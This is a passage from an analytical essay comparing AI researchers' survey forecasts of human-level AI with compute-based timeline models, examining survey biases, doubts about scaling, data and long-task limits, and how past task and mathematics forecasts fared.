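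In 2016 the median respondent thought that progress would have been 50% lower with either the smaller fall in hardware costs or half as much progress in algorithms. The figures were 40% for both training data and funding, and 30% for researcher effort. Only about 60 to 70 people answered each part. In the much larger 2023 survey, hardware costs had the largest estimated effect, while algorithms and researcher effort had the smallest.

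Researchers have not overlooked compute, since they rated cheaper hardware at least as highly as any other input in both years. But their estimates for the five inputs are fairly even, which goes against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. Grace and colleagues, who point this out, also suspect that some people misunderstood the question, because an unexpectedly large number answered 0% or 100%.

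Researchers' answers, 50% for the smaller fall in hardware cost and 40% for halved spending, are much higher than a simple compute model would give. If the cost of hardware falls by a factor of 5 instead of 20, a fixed budget buys a quarter as much computation, a loss of 0.6 orders of magnitude. At the growth rate in Cotra's 2020 model, effective compute rises by about 5.6 orders of magnitude in ten years, so the loss is about 11% of the decade's progress. At the faster rate in Epoch AI's data, it is about 6%. Halving the money spent loses 0.3 orders of magnitude, or 3% to 5% of the decade's progress.

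Part of the difference is reasonable. Cheap hardware also lets researchers run more experiments, which leads to better algorithms, and this simple calculation leaves that out. The examples in the question may also have influenced people's answers. The hardware example shows how someone could arrive at 75%, while the researcher effort example uses 50%.

Still, few respondents can have been measuring progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute, as modellers do. A person can believe that compute has been extremely important without asking how much more compute AI needs or when a company could pay for it. The answers to this question are therefore evidence that researchers don't ignore compute, but they don't show whether researchers have worked through the argument about dates.

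### Whether more thought brings earlier dates

If researchers give late dates because they have thought little about the question, those who have thought more should give earlier ones. In their preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues compare HLMI dates by region, years in the field and number of citations, but not by how much respondents had thought about the question. They have published the anonymised answers, so others could make this comparison.

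The 2023 respondents' combined forecast gives HLMI a chance of roughly 15% by 2029, since it passes 10% in 2027 and 20% in 2031. Suppose that 39% of them had given the timing a lot or a great deal of thought, as in 2016. If this group had agreed with Epoch AI's model and given an average of 50% by 2029, the overall average would have been at least 19.5%, even if everybody else had answered 0%. So whatever else the comparison showed, this group must have been more doubtful on average than the model.

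If everybody else gave a 10% chance by 2029, the people who had thought more gave about 23%. The combined curve reaches 23% in about 2033, so this group would be about four years ahead of it. In the extreme case where everybody else gave 0%, this group gave 38% and was about twelve years ahead. If the rest of the field would move to the same dates after thinking as much, lack of thought accounts for about four of the 18 years between the HLMI date and Epoch AI's, and at most twelve.

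An obvious weakness of this estimate is that people can think a lot about HLMI without considering compute. The 7.6% who had made the timing a special interest might be a better guide, but they are so few that they could all have agreed with Epoch AI without changing the average much.

Lack of thought may explain why the wording of the question had such a large effect, since people without a settled view are presumably easier to sway. But it cannot directly explain the 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because random assignment should have made the two groups equally thoughtful.

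Researchers' answers about the danger of AI do vary with how much they have thought about it. The median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster was 9% among those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines and 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues warn that thinking may not have caused the difference, because people who are already worried have more reason to think about the subject. The same would apply to dates, since somebody who expects HLMI in ten years has more reason to read about it than somebody who expects it in a hundred.

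The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a harder test for this explanation. Its members answer questions about AI every month, so they have far more practice than somebody who fills in one short survey. Yet its experts gave a later date for AGI than respondents to the 2023 survey gave for HLMI. The panel is a different mix of people, and regular forecasting doesn't guarantee that they have studied compute. But if a little more attention were enough to bring people close to the models, the panel's dates should have been close to the models' dates.

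A few people have studied compute and still expect advanced AI to take a long time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize and has argued publicly that advanced AI is several decades away. Erdil is only one example, but his case rules out the strongest version of the explanation, that everyone who understands the compute argument accepts an early date.

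### Differences between groups

People who attend conferences on human-level AI have presumably thought about it more than most researchers, and they give earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a median date of 2040 among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence and 2050 among highly cited AI researchers. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that attendees of a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than attendees of two mainstream conferences.

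But people choose which conferences to attend, and someone who thinks human-level AI is a century away is unlikely to spend a week at a meeting about it. Müller and Bostrom's invitation also mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*. This could have attracted people interested in the idea, although the invitation urged even those who thought the exercise futile to reply. For this reason, the blog Slate Star Codex welcomed the 2016 AI Impacts survey as a better cross-section of mainstream opinion. A ten-year difference between the groups therefore probably overstates the effect of thinking about the subject.

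A 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh suggests that knowing less does not lead people to give later dates. Walsh asked experts almost the same question as AI Impacts. The median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2057 that AI Impacts' respondents gave to the comparable form of its question. Walsh also asked non-experts, who had presumably thought least about the technical obstacles, and their dates were typically decades earlier than the experts'.

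Differences between regions are harder to explain on technical grounds. Grace and colleagues found that researchers from Asia gave earlier dates than those from North America in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. The two groups publish at the same conferences, and many of those from Asia now work elsewhere. If everyone had reached their date by weighing the same evidence about compute, where they went to university should hardly matter. Many respondents seem to have drawn on a general attitude to technology picked up from the people around them.

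Neither years in the field nor number of citations predicted the HLMI dates respondents gave in 2016 or 2023. Senior researchers have watched training runs grow for longer than students have, but this does not seem to have led them to give different dates.

### Who answers surveys and who builds models

The researchers who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. AI Impacts contrasts the 15% response rate of its 2023 survey with 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey, while the 4% counts only the 4,260 responses they analysed. The 7.6% is the fairer comparison, because AI Impacts also counts people who answered only some of the questions. Much of the difference is probably because AI Impacts paid its respondents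 and O'Donovan and colleagues did not.

A low response rate matters only if non-respondents have different views. For the 85% who didn't respond to account for the whole 18-year gap, their dates would have to be about 21 years earlier, on average, than those of respondents. The typical non-respondent in 2023 would then have expected HLMI by 2026, which is very hard to believe.

Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who had responded with 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. People in industry are more likely to have seen large training runs first-hand, so their lower response rate could matter here. But most of the characteristics Grace and colleagues checked had little influence on the dates respondents gave for HLMI.

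Researchers from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, which made the published date slightly later. If they made up 30% of respondents, their true share would be about 36%. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so correcting their share would make the published date less than a year earlier.

Selection bias is probably a more serious problem among modellers. Fewer than a dozen people produced all the compute-based dates from 2020 to 2026. Somebody who finds the approach unconvincing has little reason to spend months building a model, so published models mostly come from people who already take the argument seriously.

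These people also know each other's work. An early review by Coefficient Giving, a funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, called the forecasting of human-level AI a "small field" and traced much of the best recent work to AI Impacts, which had itself built on the work of a few institutes and futurists. The same funder published Cotra's model and paid for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and Grace and colleagues thank both Cotra and Kokotajlo for their help. Most of the survey's respondents, however, come from outside this group.

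Karnofsky accepts the criticism that the discussion is too small, too homogeneous and too insular, but he replies that critics can only find the flaws in an argument once someone has written it down. Before Open Philanthropy had detailed reports, he writes, he and his colleagues talked to AI researchers and economists but could not explain their case clearly enough for anyone to refute it. They later paid machine-learning researchers to review Cotra's report. The reviewers weighed its compute argument, and some still disagreed with the report on significant points, although Karnofsky did not think any of them had shown that it contradicted a clear consensus.

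### Whether the argument would change their minds

An experiment on AI risk, a related subject, suggests that hearing the other side's case may not change people's dates much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which 22 people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The worried group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. They spent weeks studying each other's arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved substantially towards the other.

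The participants were debating risk, not dates, and a person can expect advanced AI by 2030 and still think it harmless. Views about dates may also be easier to change than views about risk, since hardware prices and the size of training runs are easier to check than the goals of a future machine. And the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, whereas many survey respondents seem to have no firm opinion.

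AI Impacts could test whether researchers have weighed the compute argument by showing a random half of its next respondents a page on the growth of compute and the main estimates of how much advanced AI requires, then asking everyone for a date. If the half who read the page gave dates ten years earlier than the rest, lack of exposure to the argument would explain a good part of the gap. A difference of a year or two would suggest that most researchers either already knew the argument or did not find it convincing. The page would also need to include the main objections, because otherwise earlier dates might only show that respondents are swayed by whatever they have just read.

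## The case that researchers know the compute argument and doubt it

Researchers may understand the compute argument and reject one of its premises. If so, a page of charts about training runs would hardly change their dates. AI Impacts' respondents already rated cheaper hardware at least as highly as any other cause of past progress, but they could still doubt that more compute will be enough to produce advanced AI.

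### The premise that compute is enough

A compute-based model gives the year in which somebody can afford a certain amount of effective compute. To turn that year into a date for advanced AI, the modeller has to assume that developers will know how to use the compute. The strict version of this assumption is that existing methods need only more compute and data. The loose version is that developers still need new methods but will find them along the way. Convergence Analysis says that Cotra's model and Epoch AI's both assume the "scaling hypothesis", the idea that larger training runs will keep producing more capable systems.

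The loose version is enough for the models, because effective compute already includes gains from better algorithms. But modellers count those gains as reductions in the compute needed for training, so it is hard to account for an invention that gives AI an ability no amount of compute could have produced without it.

Karnofsky concedes that Cotra's method treats compute as the only major obstacle, and that there are probably others. For example, developers have to let a system try a task a huge number of times to learn it, which may be prohibitively difficult for some tasks. He still gave even odds of transformative AI by 2060, partly because developers would have about forty years and strong incentives to solve such problems.

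That defence gets weaker as the compute date gets earlier. Epoch AI's median of 2029 left developers six years, instead of forty, to find the missing ideas. The AI Futures Project's forecasters can answer that automated researchers would do decades of work in a year or two, but this assumes that AI can already find those ideas.

### How many researchers accept it

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the results of a survey of 475 people, conducted for a report on the future of AI research. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that adding compute and data to current AI models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Van der Weij notes that about two-thirds of respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies.

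The 76% may come from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which parts of the survey to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, according to AAAI (2025). The question about scaling also tests only the strict version of the premise, that scaling is enough without any new invention. A researcher who expects AGI in 2028 but thinks it needs one more invention should answer "very unlikely".

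An earlier survey has the same limitation but offers better evidence that researchers knew the argument. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed that scaling up "established existing techniques", with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP.

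Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree. The average guess was 47%, the largest error in the survey. Researchers who think half their field believes in scaling have presumably heard the case for it. However, respondents guessed by choosing one of five ranges, and people with no idea would also have averaged about 50%, so this doesn't prove they knew the argument well.

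The same respondents took AI seriously. Of them, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI, and 73% thought it plausible that automation would change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many seem to have thought that large models were part of the answer but something else was missing. About half expected systems to need explicit representations of linguistic structure, which surprised Michael and colleagues. The sample was small (327 people, about 5% of those eligible), and they answered half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

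No survey from 2026 seems to have repeated either question. The Forecasting Research Institute came close in its spring survey, which asked its panel what would enable or block AGI by 2040. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a November survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That suggests they take current systems seriously, but it doesn't necessarily mean they expect AI to match people at everything. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford AI100 report* that Stanford's long-running study of AI had found scaling to be hitting limits. This is a study panel's judgement, so it can't show whether the 76% has risen or fallen.

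Even some leaders of AI companies do not rely on the strict version of the compute argument. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described his company's effort as half scaling and half innovation, according to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects such remarks.

### Missing abilities

The strongest technical objection is that current systems lack some abilities altogether, and making the systems larger improves the abilities they have without adding the missing ones. Continual learning is one example. A new accountant learns the habits of the firm's clients over months. A language model's training ends before customers use it, and although it can keep notes, the model itself does not change as it works. A larger model would start with more knowledge but would still not learn on the job. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists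 the lack of continual learning among the shortcomings that AAAI's panel identified, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told AFP in 2025 that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He argues that they have no internal model of how the world works. He proposes instead a system that learns by observing the world and predicting it in abstract terms, rather than word by word. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, a sceptical essay, argues that models learn far less from video than from text even though compute and footage are both plentiful, so more of both would not help.

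*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a still stronger form of the objection, in which current systems also lack the creativity to invent their own replacements. If that is right, automating AI research would speed up engineering, but people would still have to make the crucial discovery.

Defenders of the compute argument reply that lists of missing abilities have gone out of date. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers could take over a job only if programmers could plan for every contingency. Systems that learn from raw text made this assumption obsolete within a decade. The futurist Ray Kurzweil ignored what computers could do in 1999 and compared their speed with the brain's, which he put at about 10¹⁶ operations a second. He forecast human-level AI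 for 2029, the same year as Epoch AI's median for transformative AI.

New methods have also arrived often. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that the current causes of progress should last until at least 2028 and that new ones have appeared every couple of years. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some researchers felt that something was missing. They were right that its methods were not enough, but within about two years developers had supplied the missing methods with reasoning models and systems that use software tools, as the loose version of the premise would predict.

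*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and estimates how long a replacement would take. It uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. If the last advance of a given size came *t* years ago, the chance of another within *s* years is *s* ÷ (*s* + *t*). Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years ago, so an advance of similar size has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within nine. An advance as large as modern deep learning, which dates from about 2010, has a 25% chance of arriving within roughly five years and a 50% chance within roughly sixteen.

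This is a crude way to forecast inventions. The next big one might not be the one AGI needs, and if AGI needs two or three, the wait could be much longer. But the calculation shows that doubting language models is not enough to justify a late date. LeCun doubts them, yet in October 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which is well before the survey's 2047, though he thought it could take much longer.

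### Limits on data

Language models learn from a finite supply of text written by people. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would use up the stock of good public text between 2026 and 2032. If so, a company could afford ten times as much compute but have no new text to train on.

Developers now get much of their training signal by having a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests, and reinforcing whatever worked. More compute allows more attempts, so it can partly make up for a shortage of data.

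This has gone furthest in programming and mathematics. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI systems often finish very large software projects when the results are easy to check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. At least half of these experts therefore thought AI would probably contribute to a deep mathematical discovery, although designing a new kind of AI is a different problem from proving a theorem.

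The objection still applies to work that nobody can check quickly. It may take years to find out whether a research programme or a company's strategy was good, so a system can't make a million attempts and learn from the results. Karnofsky's worry about giving AI enough tries is relevant here. Modellers have to hope that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to this kind of work, or that AI systems learn to judge it themselves.

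### Long tasks

An AI system can do well on short tasks and still often fail at long ones, because errors accumulate. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a ten-step task about 90% of the time but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI fails at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

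The same arithmetic also supports the modellers' case. If developers halve the error rate per step, from 1% to 0.5%, the system completes two hundred steps as often as it used to complete one hundred. The length of software task that AI could complete with 50% reliability doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the length for 80% reliability was 1.5 hours in April 2026. In May, METR tested a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model and measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

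AI can fail at freelance jobs yet complete long software projects because a client's brief is often vague and no automatic test can tell whether the client will be happy. In Redwood Research's post, the author expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a person years, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Yet the author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 rose only from about 15% to just under 30%. Someone can therefore accept nearly all the evidence about long tasks and still think automated research by 2028 is unlikely.

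### Physical work

Robots may take a long time to build and test, but most modellers forecast events that don't require robots. Physical experience is a problem for their premise only if a mind can't become intelligent without it.

AAAI's chapter on embodied AI defends this idea. Writers leave out the common sense they expect readers to share, so a system that learns only from text never acquires it. Watching video does not teach a system how to act either. A robot that pushes a cup off a table can test its predictions about cause and effect, while a passive observer mostly learns which events tend to occur together. A third of respondents chose to answer this part of the survey, and 75% of them agreed that embodiment was important for the future of AI research.

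But the same chapter says that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes, and that there is no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots. Developers may already have most of the parts. Simulated worlds could also provide some of the experience, though the chapter leaves open whether they are realistic enough. Of the researchers' objections, this one seems the least damaging to forecasts of automated coding or office work.

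### Erdil's late date from compute reasoning

Some people who reason about compute for a living also predict late dates. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median date of about 2045 for AI to automate all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years. His median is close to the survey's date for HLMI, although automating all remote work is a much easier milestone.

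Erdil estimates that people worldwide earn roughly $20 trillion a year from work they can do from home, so he expects the AI industry's revenue to reach about that level when AI can do all of that work. Revenue at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, would get there in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate, but would take centuries if it kept adding the same amount each quarter, as it had since early 2023. Erdil chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

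A simplified calculation shows how this produces a date two decades away. Suppose that revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, all seven take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, each one takes 1.43 times as long as the one before, and all seven take 26 years.

Erdil writes that the exact figure of 30% doesn't matter, because any slowdown would lead to a multi-decade forecast. This seems wrong, because in the simplified calculation a 10% slowdown per doubling gives about ten years and a 20% slowdown gives fifteen. His date depends on a fairly sharp slowdown. To support one, he cites the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

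Erdil's second argument also uses a compute model, but it estimates the compute needed to run enough advanced AI to do the world's remote work, whereas most modellers estimate the compute needed to train it. He doubts that AI will be much more efficient than the brain at such work. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at long research tasks. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as the tasks get harder for machines.

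He estimates that a human brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or roughly 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips provided about 4 × 10²¹ in total. If hardware keeps getting cheaper at its current rate and the world spends $10 trillion a year on it, the total will reach 10²⁶ in twenty years, ten times the figure for all human brains.

Erdil also doubts that AI research will accelerate dramatically once AI can do it. He argues that research requires both ideas and compute for experiments, and that a researcher's job is messier than writing code. He gave a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. METR's later finding that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic is some evidence against him, but a speed-up of around 1.7 times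 is far below ten. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) was still making a sceptical case about self-improving AI in September 2026.

Tamay Besiroglu is a stronger example, because he helped to create Epoch AI's Direct Approach, the method behind the 2029 median, yet his dates are far from those of his co-author, Matthew Barnett. In 2025, the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Besiroglu and Erdil as having dates of 2045 or later. Barnett thought he himself probably had the earliest dates at Epoch AI, and in its *Disagreements on AGI timelines* he describes himself and Erdil as being at opposite ends of the organisation's range of views.

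Recent progress has led many forecasters to expect advanced AI sooner. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks the dates of prominent forecasters, including Erdil and Besiroglu, and finds that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. They may still disagree about what the progress means. Epoch AI reports that, in a set of forecasts for 2025, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later.

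### How doubt moves the median

A forecaster can put doubt about the premise into a compute model as a single number. Let *q* be the probability that compute is not enough, so that developers can afford the model's requirement but still lack some necessary method. The chance that advanced AI has arrived by a given year is then

*P = (1 − q) × M + q × D*

*M* is the compute model's probability for that year. *D* is the probability of arrival by that year if compute is not enough and someone must first find the missing method.

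*M* here consists of straight lines joining three points on Epoch AI's curve: 50% in 2029, about 85% in 2047 and 90% in 2084. *D* is an invented curve that rises by one percentage point a year from zero in 2023, reaching 24% in 2047 and 50% in 2073. With *q* at 40%, the probability for 2040 is 0.6 × 71% + 0.4 × 17%, or about 50%, so the median is 2040.

| *q*, the chance that compute is not enough | Median date | Years after 2029 |
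|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2029 | 0 |
| 20% | 2034 | 5 |
| 40% | 2040 | 11 |
| 57% | 2047 | 18 |
| 80% | 2064 | 35 |
| 100% | 2073 | 44 |

A little doubt delays the median by a few years, but beyond about 57% doubt, each further increase delays it much more. Nearly all of the compute model's probability falls before 2047, so any later rise in the combined probability has to come from the slow search for a missing method. Epoch AI's actual curve probably climbs faster than a straight line just after 2029, which would make the dates for 20% and 40% doubt slightly earlier.

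Forecasters have done similar things before. In a review of forecasting models, Epoch AI gave half the weight to Cotra's model, which had a median of 2052, and the other half to four models that mostly rely on other reasoning. The combined median was 2089. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* gives a 40% probability that developers will find a training method its forecast treats as essential. Cotra also included a version of *q* in her model by setting aside 10% for the possibility that all her estimates of the compute requirement were too low.

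### Which beliefs would produce the gap

In the worked example, researchers who accepted Epoch AI's model would reach the survey's 2047 if they thought there was a 57% chance (*q*) that compute is not enough. This figure depends heavily on how long they expect the search for a missing method to take. If they thought the search had no chance of succeeding before 2047, they would need a *q* of 41%. If they gave it a 40% chance by then, they would need 78%. If they gave it 50% or more, the median would be no later than 2047 for any value of *q*.

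Lindy's law predicts an advance too soon to explain the gap. Modern deep learning was about thirteen years old in 2023, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance by 2036 and a 65% chance by 2047. A researcher who accepted this estimate, and was certain that advanced AI needed one such advance as well as compute, would have a median of 2036. To reach a median of 2047, researchers have to doubt that compute is enough and also expect the missing method to take more than a couple of decades.

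The AAAI survey gives a rough idea of how much researchers doubt the compute argument. Suppose the 76% who said scaling was unlikely to succeed would give it a 20% chance on average, and the rest would give it 70%. The overall average is 32%, which leaves a 68% chance that current approaches are not enough. But *q* should be lower, because developers may find new methods in time. If they do in half of those cases, *q* is 34% and the median in the worked example is 2038. If they never do, *q* is 68% and the median is 2056.

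Real disagreement could plausibly account for about nine of the 18 years between Epoch AI's date and the survey's, and for all 18 if researchers are pessimistic about new methods. This estimate depends on guesses about what "unlikely" means and assumes that AAAI's respondents resemble AI Impacts'. Doubt about compute also doesn't explain the whole survey curve. With *q* at 57%, the example gives a probability of about 28% by 2031, but the survey gives 20%. Researchers therefore probably also think Epoch AI's early dates are too early even if compute is enough.

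Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A *q* of 57% for the whole field could therefore be an average across people who are nearly sure that scaling will work and people who are nearly sure that it won't.

Doubt about compute can't explain the 69 years between HLMI and FAOL, since random assignment should have given both groups the same doubts.

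*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests watching whether training runs that cost $10 billion or more produce models that are better at long problems unlike anything in their training. *q* should fall if they do, and rise if the models remain brittle despite the extra compute. Higher benchmark scores alone will not settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them.

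## How the forecasts have fared so far

The main dates forecast for advanced AI have not yet arrived, but researchers and modellers also made smaller predictions that can already be checked. Researchers predicted when AI would be able to do dozens of individual tasks, and modellers made assumptions about how fast compute would grow. Both groups mostly underestimated the pace of change, with some exceptions.

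### The tasks of 2016 and 2022

In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would manage each of 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. In 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared each median date with his best estimate of the year AI first did the task. Researchers had been too pessimistic about six tasks and too optimistic about six. AI beat top poker players in 2019 and wrote good high school history essays in 2023, both in the year forecast. Only one result fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. AI had not beaten the best players of the video game Angry Birds, though researchers had been nearly sure it would by then.

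A mostly new group of researchers answered the same questions in the 2022 survey, and their forecasts were much worse. By the time Alexander graded the forecasts, AI had done nine of the tasks, all before the median dates. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon.

| Task | 2016 date | 2022 date | First done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
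| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–2022 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

AI had already done some of these tasks when the 2022 respondents gave dates for them. Those answers are hard to interpret, because people who see an old achievement on a list of future ones may assume they have misunderstood the question. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey closed, could do five of the tasks. Respondents had predicted that those five were between four and ten years away.

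Alexander suspects that researchers pick a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, whatever year they are asked. If so, the 2016 group was partly lucky. Between the two surveys, the typical forecast date for a task moved three years later. It would not have moved if researchers had stuck to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years. The forecasts also look like round numbers of years. In 2016, 15 of the 32 were exactly ten years ahead. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years ahead and another six were exactly ten.

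Researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do tasks. The correlation between the tasks they expected AI to do soonest in 2022 and the tasks it actually did was only 0.1 to 0.2.

These grades are rough, and Alexander himself calls them subjective. For example, he counts two tasks as done in his table for 2016 but not in his tables for 2022: transcribing accented speech as well as a person, and building a three-dimensional scene from a video. Both are among the six tasks on which the 2016 group seemed too pessimistic, so a stricter grader would count only four.

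The wording of the question can determine whether a forecast turns out too early or too late. Researchers who named a year in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects by 2020. Those who gave probabilities instead reached 50% for 2026. AI managed it in 2021, so the first group was a year too early and the second was five years too late.

Fewer forecasts from the 2023 survey can be checked, because most of its dates are still ahead. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment site, write a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work, and download and fine-tune a language model by itself. The two programming tasks look likely to come early, since AI could complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by May 2026. The forecast date for AI to write a bestselling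 novel moved from 2046 in the first survey to 2032 in the second and, according to AI Impacts, about 2030 in the third. It is too soon to say whether any of those dates was right.

### The miss on mathematics

The surveys' clearest error concerns mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median answer was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

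AI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that one of the company's unreleased systems produced. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody had known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity in a finite time. The proof shows that it can. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

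On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it while working with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the argument is more than 250,000 pages long and comes with millions of lines of Lean code.

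*AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) also lists Erdős's unit distance conjecture among the long-standing problems solved in 2026 with substantial help from AI. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts dozens of problems solved within a few months and calls the best AI systems superhuman at finding solutions.

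The researchers expected a wait of about 30 years, but the actual wait was 21 months. The 2023 respondents were slightly closer, with a date of 2050. The 2024 date was four years later, but a difference that small could easily come from a new sample or a different way of combining answers.

The surveys also asked about an easier mathematical task, proving new theorems fit for a top journal. Researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast 2066, those surveyed in 2022 forecast 2037, and the combined forecast in 2023 was 2045. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem easily meets that standard, so these forecasts were at least 40, 11 and 19 years too late.

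Whether an unaided machine did the work is somewhat debatable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits mathematicians at OpenAI with the Navier–Stokes result and notes that it caused controversy, which Harrison Dupré describes as a dispute about credit. Alpöge's proof was openly a collaboration. A strict judge might count the first result but not the second. The error is nearly three decades, though, so how strictly the results are judged makes little difference.

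Other forecasters missed it too. The median expert on the LEAP panel in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly. Todd, who was on the panel, gave 7% by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to get it right, with a July 2025 prediction that the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

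Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He did not expect AI to master hard problems with known answers so quickly, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving those and having new ideas. Many researchers who doubt that compute is enough also suspect there is such a gap. The results of 2026 are evidence against it in mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt, but they are weaker evidence about fields where attempts can't be checked this way.

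### Benchmarks, long tasks and revenue

Todd also compared LEAP's forecasts with what happened on other subjects, including FrontierMath, which has very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro, which has competitive programming problems. Todd's forecasts for both were higher than most of the panel's, and AI still passed his forecast scores at least a year early.

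A second set of forecasts comes from an AI Digest survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Most followed AI Digest's newsletter or social media. They tended to expect advanced AI soon, and half thought HLMI would arrive by 2030. Epoch AI graded their forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
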